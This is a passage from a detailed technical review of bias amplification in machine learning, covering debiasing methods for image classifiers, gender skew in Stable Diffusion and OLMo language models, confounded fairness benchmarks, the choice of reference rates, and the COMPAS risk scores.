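Their explanation is that information about a group often overlaps with information the model needs. If a loan applicant's employment history lists "nurse", a bank can guess that the applicant is a woman, but it also needs the employment history to assess the loan. To check this, they trained a network only on colour images, so that telling colour from grey could not help it. A simple classifier could still use the network's internal values to tell colour images from grey ones with 82% accuracy. Forcing a network to lose such information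 is likely to damage useful features too.

Adversarial training did not remove the information either. A simple classifier could still recognise colour 78% of the time afterwards, down from 99%. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models and also found that sensitive information stayed in the internal values. They attribute the reduction in bias to loss functions that balance the subgroups. All the methods became more biased as one group became rarer, and the results of some varied a lot with the random seed.

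The results may conflict partly because the data differ. In COCO, the links between objects and gender are mostly moderate, and the network had already learned general features from ImageNet. In the colour and grey images, the link was 95%, and the network was trained from scratch. When label and attribute are that hard to separate, a critic can hardly penalise information about one without penalising information about the other. An adversarial method also brought almost no improvement in Do and colleagues' tests, where the links were even stronger.

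### A separate last layer for each group

The best method in Zeyu Wang and colleagues' comparison reached 92.0% accuracy and reduced the skew to 0.004. It gives the network a shared body and two final layers, one trained only on colour images and the other only on grey images. Every image used to train the grey layer is grey, so greyness cannot help that layer predict the label.

Each final layer still learns that some labels are common in its own group, so the method adds the scores from both layers for a new image. The colour layer favours the five kinds of object that were mostly in colour and the grey layer favours the other five, so the two preferences should largely cancel. Using only the layer that matched the image gave just 88.9%, probably because nothing offset that layer's preference.

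The method needs a group label for every training example but not for new images. Each final layer learns from only part of the data, which could become a problem with many groups or few examples. The 2021 paper *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* found that existing remedies become much less effective when training data are scarce.

### Methods that need no group labels

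Many datasets do not include group labels. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software package for comparing bias mitigation methods, sorts them by whether they need these labels. Methods that don't need them rely on an assumption about what a spurious feature looks like.

A common assumption is that spurious features are easy to learn. Do and colleagues briefly train a first network with a loss that exaggerates its reliance on easy cues, then use its probability for the correct label as a substitute for $P(t\mid a)$. Examples that this network gets wrong receive large weights. In hair colour classification, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 87.5%, about as high as with the true group labels. But if the first network trains for too long, it learns the label itself, and its probability is no longer a meaningful basis for the weights. A related method by Nam and colleagues lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 80.2%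 in one of these tests.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, instead look for exceptions by their position in feature space, where a network represents each image as a list of numbers. If a spurious feature is strong enough, the exceptions lie closer to the centre of another label than to that of their own. The method uses this to split each label's examples into two parts, weights the parts equally to estimate an unbiased centre, and adjusts the features towards it. This raised accuracy in the worst group by about 20 points on average and took only minutes.

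In their simplified model, the split works if

$$(2\rho-1)^2B^4>1,$$

where $\rho$ is how often the spurious feature matches the label and $B$ is its strength relative to the true features. A feature that matches 95% of the time only has to be slightly stronger than the true ones. The child in the kitchen example matched the label 62.5% of the time, so it would have to be more than twice as strong. The method is therefore better suited to near-complete associations than to the weak, scattered cues that may remain in a balanced dataset. Three of the same researchers address one weakness of this approach in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), which compares several feature spaces because a bias hidden in one may be clearer in another.

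In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) score the difficulty of true and spurious features separately to choose which examples to keep. Ordinary training on as little as 10% of the data then outperformed other remedies.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, repair a model after training by freezing its parameters and learning which internal units to switch off. On hair colour, the smaller network was right 89.7% of the time on unbiased test data, compared with 76.5% for the full one. With guessed group labels, it reached 87.5%. Much of the gain comes from the familiar technique of weighting rare combinations more heavily, applied here during the search for units to remove. In a test with digits, the search reached 91.9% without this weighting and 96.0% with it, while an extra penalty on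 group information added only 0.1 points. The method struggled with two spurious colours at once, where accuracy on images that conflicted with both rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

*No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) proposes a way to reduce bias without retraining. While the model runs, the method subtracts the difference between its average activations for the majority and minority groups. This requires some examples from each group.

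### Writing the missing examples

If a combination is very rare, weighting makes a few examples count many times. *BRIDGE the Gap* addresses this for high-scoring English learners, who make up less than 4% of English learners on a typical science question. The method uses a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite another student's high-scoring answer in the style of an English learner while keeping its content. A second model discards rewritten answers that do not look like a real student's.

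The researchers trained scoring models on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions and added 20 high-scoring English-learner answers from different sources. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
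| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE reduced amplification on four of the five questions, with almost no change in accuracy. Duplicates and paraphrases helped little, presumably because they add no new content. The effects were small, and results often varied between runs by as much as the improvement, so the apparent advantage over real answers is uncertain. BRIDGE also assumes that content and style can be separated, which is plausible for short science answers but much less so for essays graded partly on language.

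### What to try first

The best first step is to collect a validation set with group labels. This takes annotation time and requires handling sensitive information, but without it a developer cannot tell whether any remedy has worked. The developer can also use it to check whether the model's average predicted probability matches the true rate within each group. If it does, the amplification comes from converting probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, and setting a separate threshold for each group removes it without retraining. Separate thresholds reduce accuracy more when the evidence about the label is weaker, and they require knowing each new person's group.

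If the probabilities are already skewed, Idrissi and colleagues recommend discarding examples until the groups are equal in size, because this trains fastest and needs no extra settings. Discarding is a poor choice when it leaves few examples per label, as on COCO. Weighting keeps all the data but requires care about when to stop training.

If a gap remains after balancing, the cause may be an unlabelled feature or a combination that is too rare. Separate final layers are worth trying if the whole training set has group labels, and adding new examples is worth trying if one combination is nearly absent. Adversarial training is harder to recommend early on because it adds a second network and a setting to tune, and its measured performance losses range from about one point of F1 on COCO to more than four points of accuracy on the colour and grey images.

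## Amplification in image generators and language models

Researchers can count a classifier's errors by comparing its output with annotators' labels for each photograph. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" has no single correct image, because a picture of a woman or a man satisfies it equally well. To look for gender bias in an image generator, researchers therefore run the same prompt many times and compare the share of images that show women with a reference rate.

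The reference rate can come from the training data or from the world, for example from employment statistics. Comparing a model's outputs with its training data shows how much bias the model added, as it does for classifiers, while comparing them with real-world rates measures the combined bias of the data and the model.

Because generators usually draw their outputs at random, one might expect a well-trained one to come close to the training rate.

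### Captions that name the gender

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested for bias amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text. Its training data come from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. They chose 62 occupations and wrote four short prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For every occupation and prompt, they generated 500 images and compared them with 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation. They used another model, CLIP, to label each person's gender, and kept only images with a single face and a confident label.

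If women make up $G$ percent of the generated images for an occupation and $T$ percent of the training images, the amplification is

$$|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

When 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of the generated ones are, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification. (The average leaves out occupations whose majority gender changed between the training images and the generated ones, so it does not cover reversals.)

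However, 59.5% of the captions state the person's gender, while the prompts never do. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of those showing men.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training images are women (an invented figure). If we remove the images whose captions contain gender words, about 6 women and 56 men remain, so women are only about 10% of the remaining mechanics. A model that had learned the captions perfectly would therefore show about 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic". Compared with the 20% in the full set of images, the model would appear to have amplified the bias by 10 points.

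The comparison itself is confounded. Gender words are common in captions but absent from prompts, and they correlate with the gender of the person pictured. So the difference between the two rates mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the wording. Seshadri and colleagues compare this confounding to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

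Gender words are only part of the mismatch. Training captions with the word "president" include presidents of companies and local associations, whereas the model responded to the prompt with heads of state, often American ones. To deal with such differences, the researchers also selected the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt:

| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification | Range over the four prompts |
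|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 to 17.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 to 13.58 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 to 12.62 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 to 8.72 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears in the last row. The researchers then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, and the average fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's amplification a little, because it includes captions that specify gender, such as "female mechanic". For those captions, the generated gender matched the original in 98.4% of cases. For captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points, which is the better estimate of what the model adds. Both averages are small, but both are statistically distinguishable from zero.

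Some of the remaining difference depends on the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Amplification for the portrait prompt was still 8.72 points after both corrections. Some of the remaining difference could also come from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which other developers had trained on data that are not public.

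These findings don't help the person who types "a photo of an engineer" and gets hardly any women, but they change the likely explanation and therefore the remedy. If the model mostly reproduces the proportion of women in its plainly captioned images, then those are the images to change. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

### How much of the skew the training data predict

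Seshadri and colleagues sampled the training images for a few dozen occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled almost all of a smaller LAION collection, with nearly 200 million pictured people. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the matching training images with their share of 100 images from Stable Diffusion. A linear fit to the training shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the generated shares. For CLIP models (which match images with text) trained on the same collection, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the test images.

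The direct pairing of gender and category in the data explains most of the pattern. The good fit is not evidence against amplification, because a generator that doubled every category's distance from an even split would also fit a straight line perfectly. The unexplained third could include amplification as well as indirect associations between words. The comparison also used every caption that contained the category, whether or not the caption resembled the prompt. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger collection, so the counts only approximate its training data.

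### One trained model, many amounts of bias

The amount of bias in generated images can change even when the training data and the trained model stay the same. Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Its *sampling settings* control this process, and a user can change them without retraining the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied these settings and measured how often the generated images followed the association in the training data.

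They trained small models on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and on BFFHQ, a collection of faces in which most people labelled "young" are women and most labelled "old" are men. They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

One setting is the *guidance scale*, which determines how closely an image follows its prompt or class. At each step the model estimates how to change a noisy image $x$ to make it resemble the training images in general, $s(x)$, and how to make it resemble those of class $y$, $s(x;y)$. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two:

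$$\tilde s(x;y)=s(x;y)+w\,\big[s(x;y)-s(x)\big]$$

On the two-class digits and the faces, bias rose with the guidance strength $w$, where $w=0$ means no guidance. At low $w$ and with fewer steps, the images followed the association less often than the training data did, and at high $w$ they followed it more often.

The digits with ten colours show more precisely what guidance does. At a high $w$, the colours of the digits 0 to 5 became more dominant, as expected. But the grey associated with the digit 9 vanished, although that association was just as strong. The average of all the colours was close to grey, and guidance pushes images away from the average. Guidance therefore strengthens whatever distinguishes a class from the rest of the data, which is often, but not always, the stereotype.

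The number of steps also affected the bias. With ten digit classes and a 90% association in the data, the association in the generated images was below 90% with few steps and above it with many. For the lawyers, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% as the researchers varied the number of steps between 6 and 250. The share kept rising with more steps, although a standard score for image quality soon levelled off. The estimates for 200 and 250 steps rest on fewer than 1,000 images each, but chance would not produce a difference of nearly four points. There is no training rate to compare with these figures, because Roos and colleagues judged that finding the right one would require Seshadri's matching procedure. The lawyer results are therefore evidence that settings change the bias, but not that the model amplified it.

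The third setting was the amount of fresh noise added between steps. In the digit experiments, more noise increased the bias, although Roos and colleagues had expected the extra randomness to produce more of the rare combinations. The noise had an effect only in the middle of the process, around when the background colour was taking shape. They tentatively suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to a typical combination, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave it. This cannot fully explain the results, because the number of steps affected the small models only when there was fresh noise, but affected Stable Diffusion without any.

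(The paper gives the strength of the association in the face data as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others. Whether a given setting amplified the bias in the faces or reduced it depends on which is right.)

These results make it hard to describe a diffusion model's amplification with a single number. Roos and colleagues argue that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to the model's learned distribution, because it follows the underlying equations most exactly. If so, using few steps reduces bias through numerical error. Developers might still want to use few steps, since image quality levels off early, but this leaves the learned association in place. Seshadri and colleagues varied the text but not the sampling settings, so settings such as guidance may account for part of the small amplification they could not explain.

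### A language model and its training text

The same comparison is harder for language models, because few developers publish the text they train on. The Allen Institute for AI does publish it for OLMo, its family of open models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared an early version, OLMo 7B, with its training text, Dolma. They retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had the model continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the plumber ..." and looked for gendered words in the results. They collected more than three million responses, using 23 prompts, four sampling settings and two further versions of the model.

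Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. The researchers scored the skew as the distance from an even split, so 0.25 means a 75/25 split. The average score was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the output of the *base model*, the version trained only to continue text. The score rose in 21 of 22 employment sectors. Changing the sampling settings or the tone of the prompt made little difference.

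This is the most direct evidence here that a language model amplified a bias in its own training text, but the size of the effect is uncertain because Thaler and colleagues scored the training text and the output differently. For the training text, they counted gendered words, so a sentence such as "The doctor called his wife" counts towards both genders. For the output, they discarded any response that contained words for both. Suppose that of 100 sentences about doctors, 60 mention only men, 20 mention only women and 20 mention both. Counting mentions gives women 40 out of 120, or 33%. Discarding the mixed sentences gives them 20 out of 80, or 25%. The change in method alone raises the skew from 0.17 to 0.25. This increase of 0.08 is most of the difference between the study's scores of 0.25 and 0.35.

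The Dolma comparison also has the problem that Seshadri and colleagues found in captions. Sentences on the web often contain a name or another sign of who the person is, while the prompts do not. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with sentences matched to the prompts.

### What later training does

Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, developers usually *fine-tune* it on examples of good answers. They often then apply *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one a judge accepted over the one the judge rejected. In Thaler and colleagues' study, fine-tuning reduced the skew from 0.35 to 0.21. After preference training, the skew was 0.25, the same as in Dolma but in the opposite direction, since the model now wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. A score that measures only distance from an even split would not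 show this reversal.

Compared with the training text, women's share rose in nearly every field, but it changed least in the jobs with the strongest male stereotype. It rose by 51 percentage points in architecture and engineering but by only 10 in construction.

The preference data may explain this. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in UltraFeedback, the answer pairs used to train the final version. Both accepted and rejected answers contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance averaged 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Judges may have preferred better answers that also happened to mention women more often. Training can't separate quality from gender balance, because the data show which answer was accepted but not why. If the two are correlated in the pairs, a model can raise its score by mentioning more women, just as an image classifier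 can raise its accuracy by relying on a child in the kitchen.

Any superficial trait can be confounded with quality in this way. Length is a familiar candidate, and some models that grade translations score the shorter version slightly higher. The explanation is still a conjecture for gender. Testing it would require repeating the preference training on pairs with equal gender balance to see whether the shift disappears.

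The newer OLMo 3 gives a reason for doubt, since most of its shift came before any preference training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* followed the model through three stages after base training: fine-tuning, preference training, and training on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage, the researchers had it write 2,400 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not give the worker's gender. They compared the results with 2025 statistics on the US workforce rather than with the training text.

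The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the last stage. If the base model made half of the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%, and a share of 10% would rise to 26%. The increase from the base model to the fine-tuned one is clear, but the later increases are less certain because the 95% confidence interval for preference training, 1.65 to 4.65, contains the other two estimates.

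The small surplus of female words in the fine-tuning examples doesn't explain that jump. The examples mostly associate the 15 occupations with men, which should have moved the model the other way.

Compared with the workforce, the model made too many workers women in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The differences between occupations remained enormous. Relative to an artist, the odds of being a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and about 170 times lower for a carpenter. Whether this counts as more bias or less depends on whether one cares about the overall share of women or about the contrast between jobs. (The researchers chose some of the 15 occupations because the base model already leaned female on them, but they found the same lean in nearly all of 84 candidates.)

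Sampling settings mattered here as well. A higher *temperature*, which makes the choice of words more random, lowered the odds of a woman.

### Do language models exaggerate human bias?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models amplify human bias as well as reflect it. Their commentary draws on experiments about gender, race, dialect, moral judgement and susceptibility to persuasion. They write that the effects are typically larger in models than in the training data or the people who produced that data.

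Those are two different claims, and the one about people has better evidence. A psychologist can give the same questionnaire to a model and to human participants and compare the answers. Comparing a model with its training data requires access to that data, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge researchers did not have in nearly all of the work they cite. One of the studies they list in support, on stereotypes in image generators, compared the images with real-world statistics, according to both Seshadri's and Roos's groups.

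The distinction matters because training text can be more skewed than the world. Dolma under-represents women in most occupations compared with the US workforce. A model that reproduced Dolma exactly would therefore exaggerate the real imbalance in many jobs without amplifying the bias in its data. Likewise, experiment participants may express less prejudice than the people who wrote the web pages a model learned from, some of whom wrote decades ago or anonymously.

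The commentary's stronger argument against the mirror view is that some biases have no obvious source in the data. It cites experiments in which language models preferred text written by language models to text written by people, and others in which models developed preferences between invented groups while choosing among equally good candidates. Because the groups were invented, the training data could not have contained stereotypes about them. But such a bias would be new, not an exaggerated old one, so it is better evidence for the broader conclusion that clean data will not be enough than for the claim that models amplify bias.

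Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to give auditors intermediate versions of their models and to disclose their data sources. The OLMo studies show why this would help. An auditor who tested only the finished OLMo 7B would have found that it favours women, but would not have seen that its base version leaned further towards men than its training text did.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

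Marin-Llobet and colleagues also expect bias to compound, because the output of today's models enters the training data of the next ones. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this by retraining a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own output. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then used the model to generate a new set of biographies and trained it on that set, repeating this process for five rounds.

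They produced the new biographies in two ways. In the *seeded* version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography. In the *few-shot* version, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch. After each round the researchers asked the model to identify the profession in real biographies. Their main bias score rises with the differences between women and men in how often it got the profession right. This is a gap in errors, not bias amplification itself. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gets about 25%:

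| Round | Seeded: bias score | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: bias score | Few-shot: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 16.36 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 18.82 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5% | 15.64 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8% | 13.93 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 13.45 | 24.6% |

With seeded text, the bias score grew by almost half. With few-shot text, it rose for two rounds and then returned nearly to where it began. By then, however, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so it may have treated women and men more alike simply because it did worse on both.

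Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of a failing model appear. The first round fits this, since the bias score rose by about three points while MMLU barely moved. But the initial training on human biographies had already raised the score by about as much, from 10.32 to 13.18, so the early rise may have little to do with the text being synthetic. They also point to the model's improving *perplexity*, a measure of how well it predicts text. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and it can improve just because that text has become more predictable.

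Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. In the seeded version, a score for several kinds of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while the model's preference for stereotyped over unstereotyped sentences about gender fell slightly overall, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

Taori and Hashimoto's simulations suggest that whether bias keeps growing in a loop of this kind depends on how the model chooses its outputs. The skew hardly changed in a model that behaved like a random sampler but grew in one that always gave its most likely answer. By the same reasoning, a text generator that samples faithfully should drift slowly, while one with a low temperature, or an image generator with a high guidance scale, should drift faster. Proskurina and colleagues' experiment with biographies does not test this because they used one temperature throughout the retraining.

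### Choosing a training rate

*Position*, the 2026 review of research on how networks learn, lists among the field's open problems how to determine in advance what training data would produce a given output. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Setting the share of training images that show women equal to that target does not reliably work, and the review states that no current training method produces the desired result.

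The experiments on Stable Diffusion explain some of the difficulty. The right training rate depends on the prompts, captions and sampling settings, so no single rate will work for everyone who uses the model. When the prompts were training captions without gender words, the output came within about two percentage points of the data on average, so the rate that matters is probably the one among images whose captions resemble what users will type. A developer who wants 25% of generated engineers to be women would try to reach 25% among training images of engineers with plain captions, and would set the guidance scale before measuring the result. Nobody has yet trained a large generator this way to see whether it works. The problem is even harder for language models, because fine-tuning moved OLMo 3 in a direction that one would not have expected from the fine-tuning examples.

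It is much easier to control the output without changing the training. Stable Diffusion nearly always generates the gender named in the prompt, so a developer could add "female" to a randomly chosen 25% of prompts for engineers and "male" to the rest. OpenAI similarly added words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts for its image generator DALL-E 2 without telling users. *Position* argues that this leaves the underlying bias intact. That is true, and it matters for every association that nobody thought to correct. But for the share of women among generated engineers, editing prompts would probably come closer to the target than any known change to the data.

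## How to test for bias without being misled

After a developer edits prompts, rebalances the training data or retrains the model, someone has to check the result. The test photographs can contain the same confounders as the training data, so a model that reacts to kitchens and sports fields can appear to react to gender.

### Confounded benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard test for comparing models. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four that measure gender bias with real photographs. (Hirota also led the 2024 study that repainted the people in COCO.) Like Meister's group, they trained networks to guess a person's gender from one kind of information at a time. Women and men were equally common, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time:

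| Benchmark | Objects in the photograph | Background, with the person blacked out | Colours | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

A list of objects was therefore enough to guess gender correctly for 71% to 81% of the people. To see whether this affects bias scores, the researchers tested two kinds of *vision-language model*, which handle both images and text.

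Generative models, such as LLaVA, answer questions about a picture. Six of them answered 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs, such as "Is the person in this image friendly?" Their bias score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. The other models, variants of CLIP, ranked photographs by how well they matched prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". Their score rises as the top 1,000 photographs move further from an even split between women and men.

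Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs and calculated the scores again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, or changed the hue or brightness. The person stayed visible, and human judges still gave the original gender in at least 99.5% of cases.

Even the weakest alterations moved scores by up to 175% for the generative models and 43% for the CLIP variants, and stronger ones by up to 203% and 51%. But the median shift across the generative models and benchmarks was about 19% with a tenth of the objects blacked out and about 20% with the slightest blur. Changing the brightness, which hardly predicts gender in three of the four benchmarks, never moved a generative model's score by as much as 10%.

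### What a large shift proves

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure reactions to spurious features instead of gender bias. The shifts do show that the surroundings affect the scores. It is harder to say whether the original scores were wrong, partly because they were so small. In the table, a negative gap means that the model answered "yes" more often for women:

| Model and benchmark | Alteration | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points | Relative shift |
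|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Slight background blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Slight background blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | 30% of objects blacked out | −1.62 | −0.73 | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects blacked out | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Large change in brightness | −1.13 | −1.04 | 8% |

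The 175% is a change of 1.6 percentage points, and no generative model's gap moved by more than about 2.1 points. Rankings based on such small gaps can easily change. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out 30% of the objects. But it had started only 0.03 points ahead of the next model, a lead that a different sample of photographs could probably have reversed.

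A percentage also doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank. Blacking out objects cut LLaVA-1.5's gap by more than half, as one would expect if the objects had caused part of it. Blurring the background made mPLUG-Owl3's gap larger. The backgrounds may have been offsetting a stronger effect of gender, or the blur itself may affect the model's output, and more so for one gender. The paper's theoretical argument rules out the second explanation only by assuming that an alteration leaves the overall mix of backgrounds unchanged. Blurring every photograph changes that mix, so a score can shift even if backgrounds and gender are unrelated.

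A score that comes entirely from the background can still correctly answer some questions. Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a test are indoors. A model is asked whether the person could be a teacher, and it answers "yes" for 50% of the indoor photographs and 30% of the outdoor ones, regardless of the person's gender. It then answers "yes" for 42% of the women and 38% of the men. Although the model ignores gender, this gap of 4 points is larger than any of the original gaps in the study.

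If someone used this model to sort photographs like these, women would get more "yes" answers than men, and the 4-point gap correctly measures that difference. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the gap between women and men in the same surroundings. That gap is zero, so hiding people's faces would not reduce the 4-point gap.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of spurious features, because nobody can label and balance them all. They suggest publishing a model's average shift, $\Delta$, next to its bias score. In their example, they judge a model with a gap of 5 points and an average shift of 10% to be more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 3 points and a shift of 50%. That judgement is questionable, because if the shifts show how far each gap can move, the first gap lies between 4.5 and 5.5 points and the second between 1.5 and 4.5, so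 the second model is no worse.

They also propose a combined score,

$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. With the shifts written as fractions, the first model gets the better score only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Whoever picks $\alpha$ can therefore decide which model wins. Publishing the two figures separately is more useful, preferably with the shifts in percentage points and with their direction.

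### One set of outputs, several reference rates

Even a test without confounders needs a rate to compare the model with. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much this choice matters by keeping a language model's outputs fixed and changing only the reference. They used FitBERT, a tool that fills gaps in sentences, with 20 templates of the form "he/she was a good cook" and 32 occupations. In one direction FitBERT chose the pronoun for a given occupation, and in the other it chose the occupation for a given pronoun. Positive scores mean amplification relative to the reference:

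| Reference rate | Occupation to pronoun | Pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally likely | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally likely | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

On average, the pronoun that fits the stereotype was about 14 points more likely than it would be under an even split, but the same outputs were less stereotyped than the actual US workforce.

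Only the Wikipedia row compares the model with text it learned from, so only that row comes close to measuring amplification in the usual sense. Its interval barely excludes zero. The reference is also rough, because Wang and Russakovsky counted gendered words near each occupation without checking whom the words referred to. They present the figures mainly to illustrate how the choice of reference changes the result.

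FitBERT favours "he" overall, which strengthens the link with men for some occupations and weakens the link with women for others. These effects largely cancel in the average, so the negative score in the last row does not show that FitBERT is unbiased.

The other references suit different purposes. An even split makes sense for a writing tool that should not guess a stranger's gender. Labour statistics suit a model meant to describe the present workforce, but the US figures would be a strange standard for a model used in India. Nor can we determine from any statistics whether a model ought to reproduce the present.

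### When matching the data is not enough

The COMPAS risk scores combine almost no amplification with very unequal false positive rates. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again within two years | 50 | 30 |
| Classed as high risk | 50 | 30 |
| High risk and arrested again | 35 | 21 |
| High risk but not arrested again | 15 | 9 |
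| False positive rate | 15 of 50 (30%) | 9 of 70 (13%) |

In each group, the number of people the tool classes as high risk equals the number the police later arrest, so amplification is zero. A high-risk classification is also right 70% of the time in both groups. Yet among people who are not later arrested, those in group 1 are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be classed as high risk. Wang and Russakovsky were not surprised by the lack of amplification, because the developers had designed COMPAS so that a given score would mean about the same chance of reoffending in each group.

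Matching the data is a sensible goal when the labels are true. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of software that detects automated social media accounts and may be biased against names from certain regions. An account is either automated or not, so a perfect detector would match the true rate for every region.

Arrest records are less trustworthy labels. A risk tool also predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Two people with identical records can behave differently, and help with housing or work might change what either does. A tool that treats risk as a fixed trait doesn't account for that possibility.

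Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that accuracy is also a poor measure when labels are biased. Suppose that 30 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but the police arrest 24 of them in the first group and only 15 in the second. A model that correctly identified who reoffended would disagree with the arrest records about 21 of the 200 people and score 89.5% for accuracy, while a model that copied the arrest records would score 100%. Making the predicted rates equal for the two groups would therefore appear to reduce accuracy even though it brought the predictions closer to the truth.

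The argument depends on what the true rates are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. They also point out that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That is a good reason to distrust accuracy measured against arrest data, but it also means nobody can confirm that equal rates are the right target.

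Their own experiment does not show that a model can be made fairer without losing accuracy. They adjusted a model until it classed nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants as high risk, then checked it against a two-year follow-up. One type of error fell from 90 cases to 3, but the other rose from 231 to 421, which raised the total from 321 to 424. Someone who distrusts arrest records will also distrust this total, so the result does little to settle the disagreement.

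The same paper reports that a model trained on the COMPAS data amplifies racial bias. This model learned to reproduce COMPAS's own high-risk classifications, not to predict arrests, so the result may not contradict Wang and Russakovsky, although it seems to. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classified as high risk by COMPAS, and 2.66 times as likely by the model.

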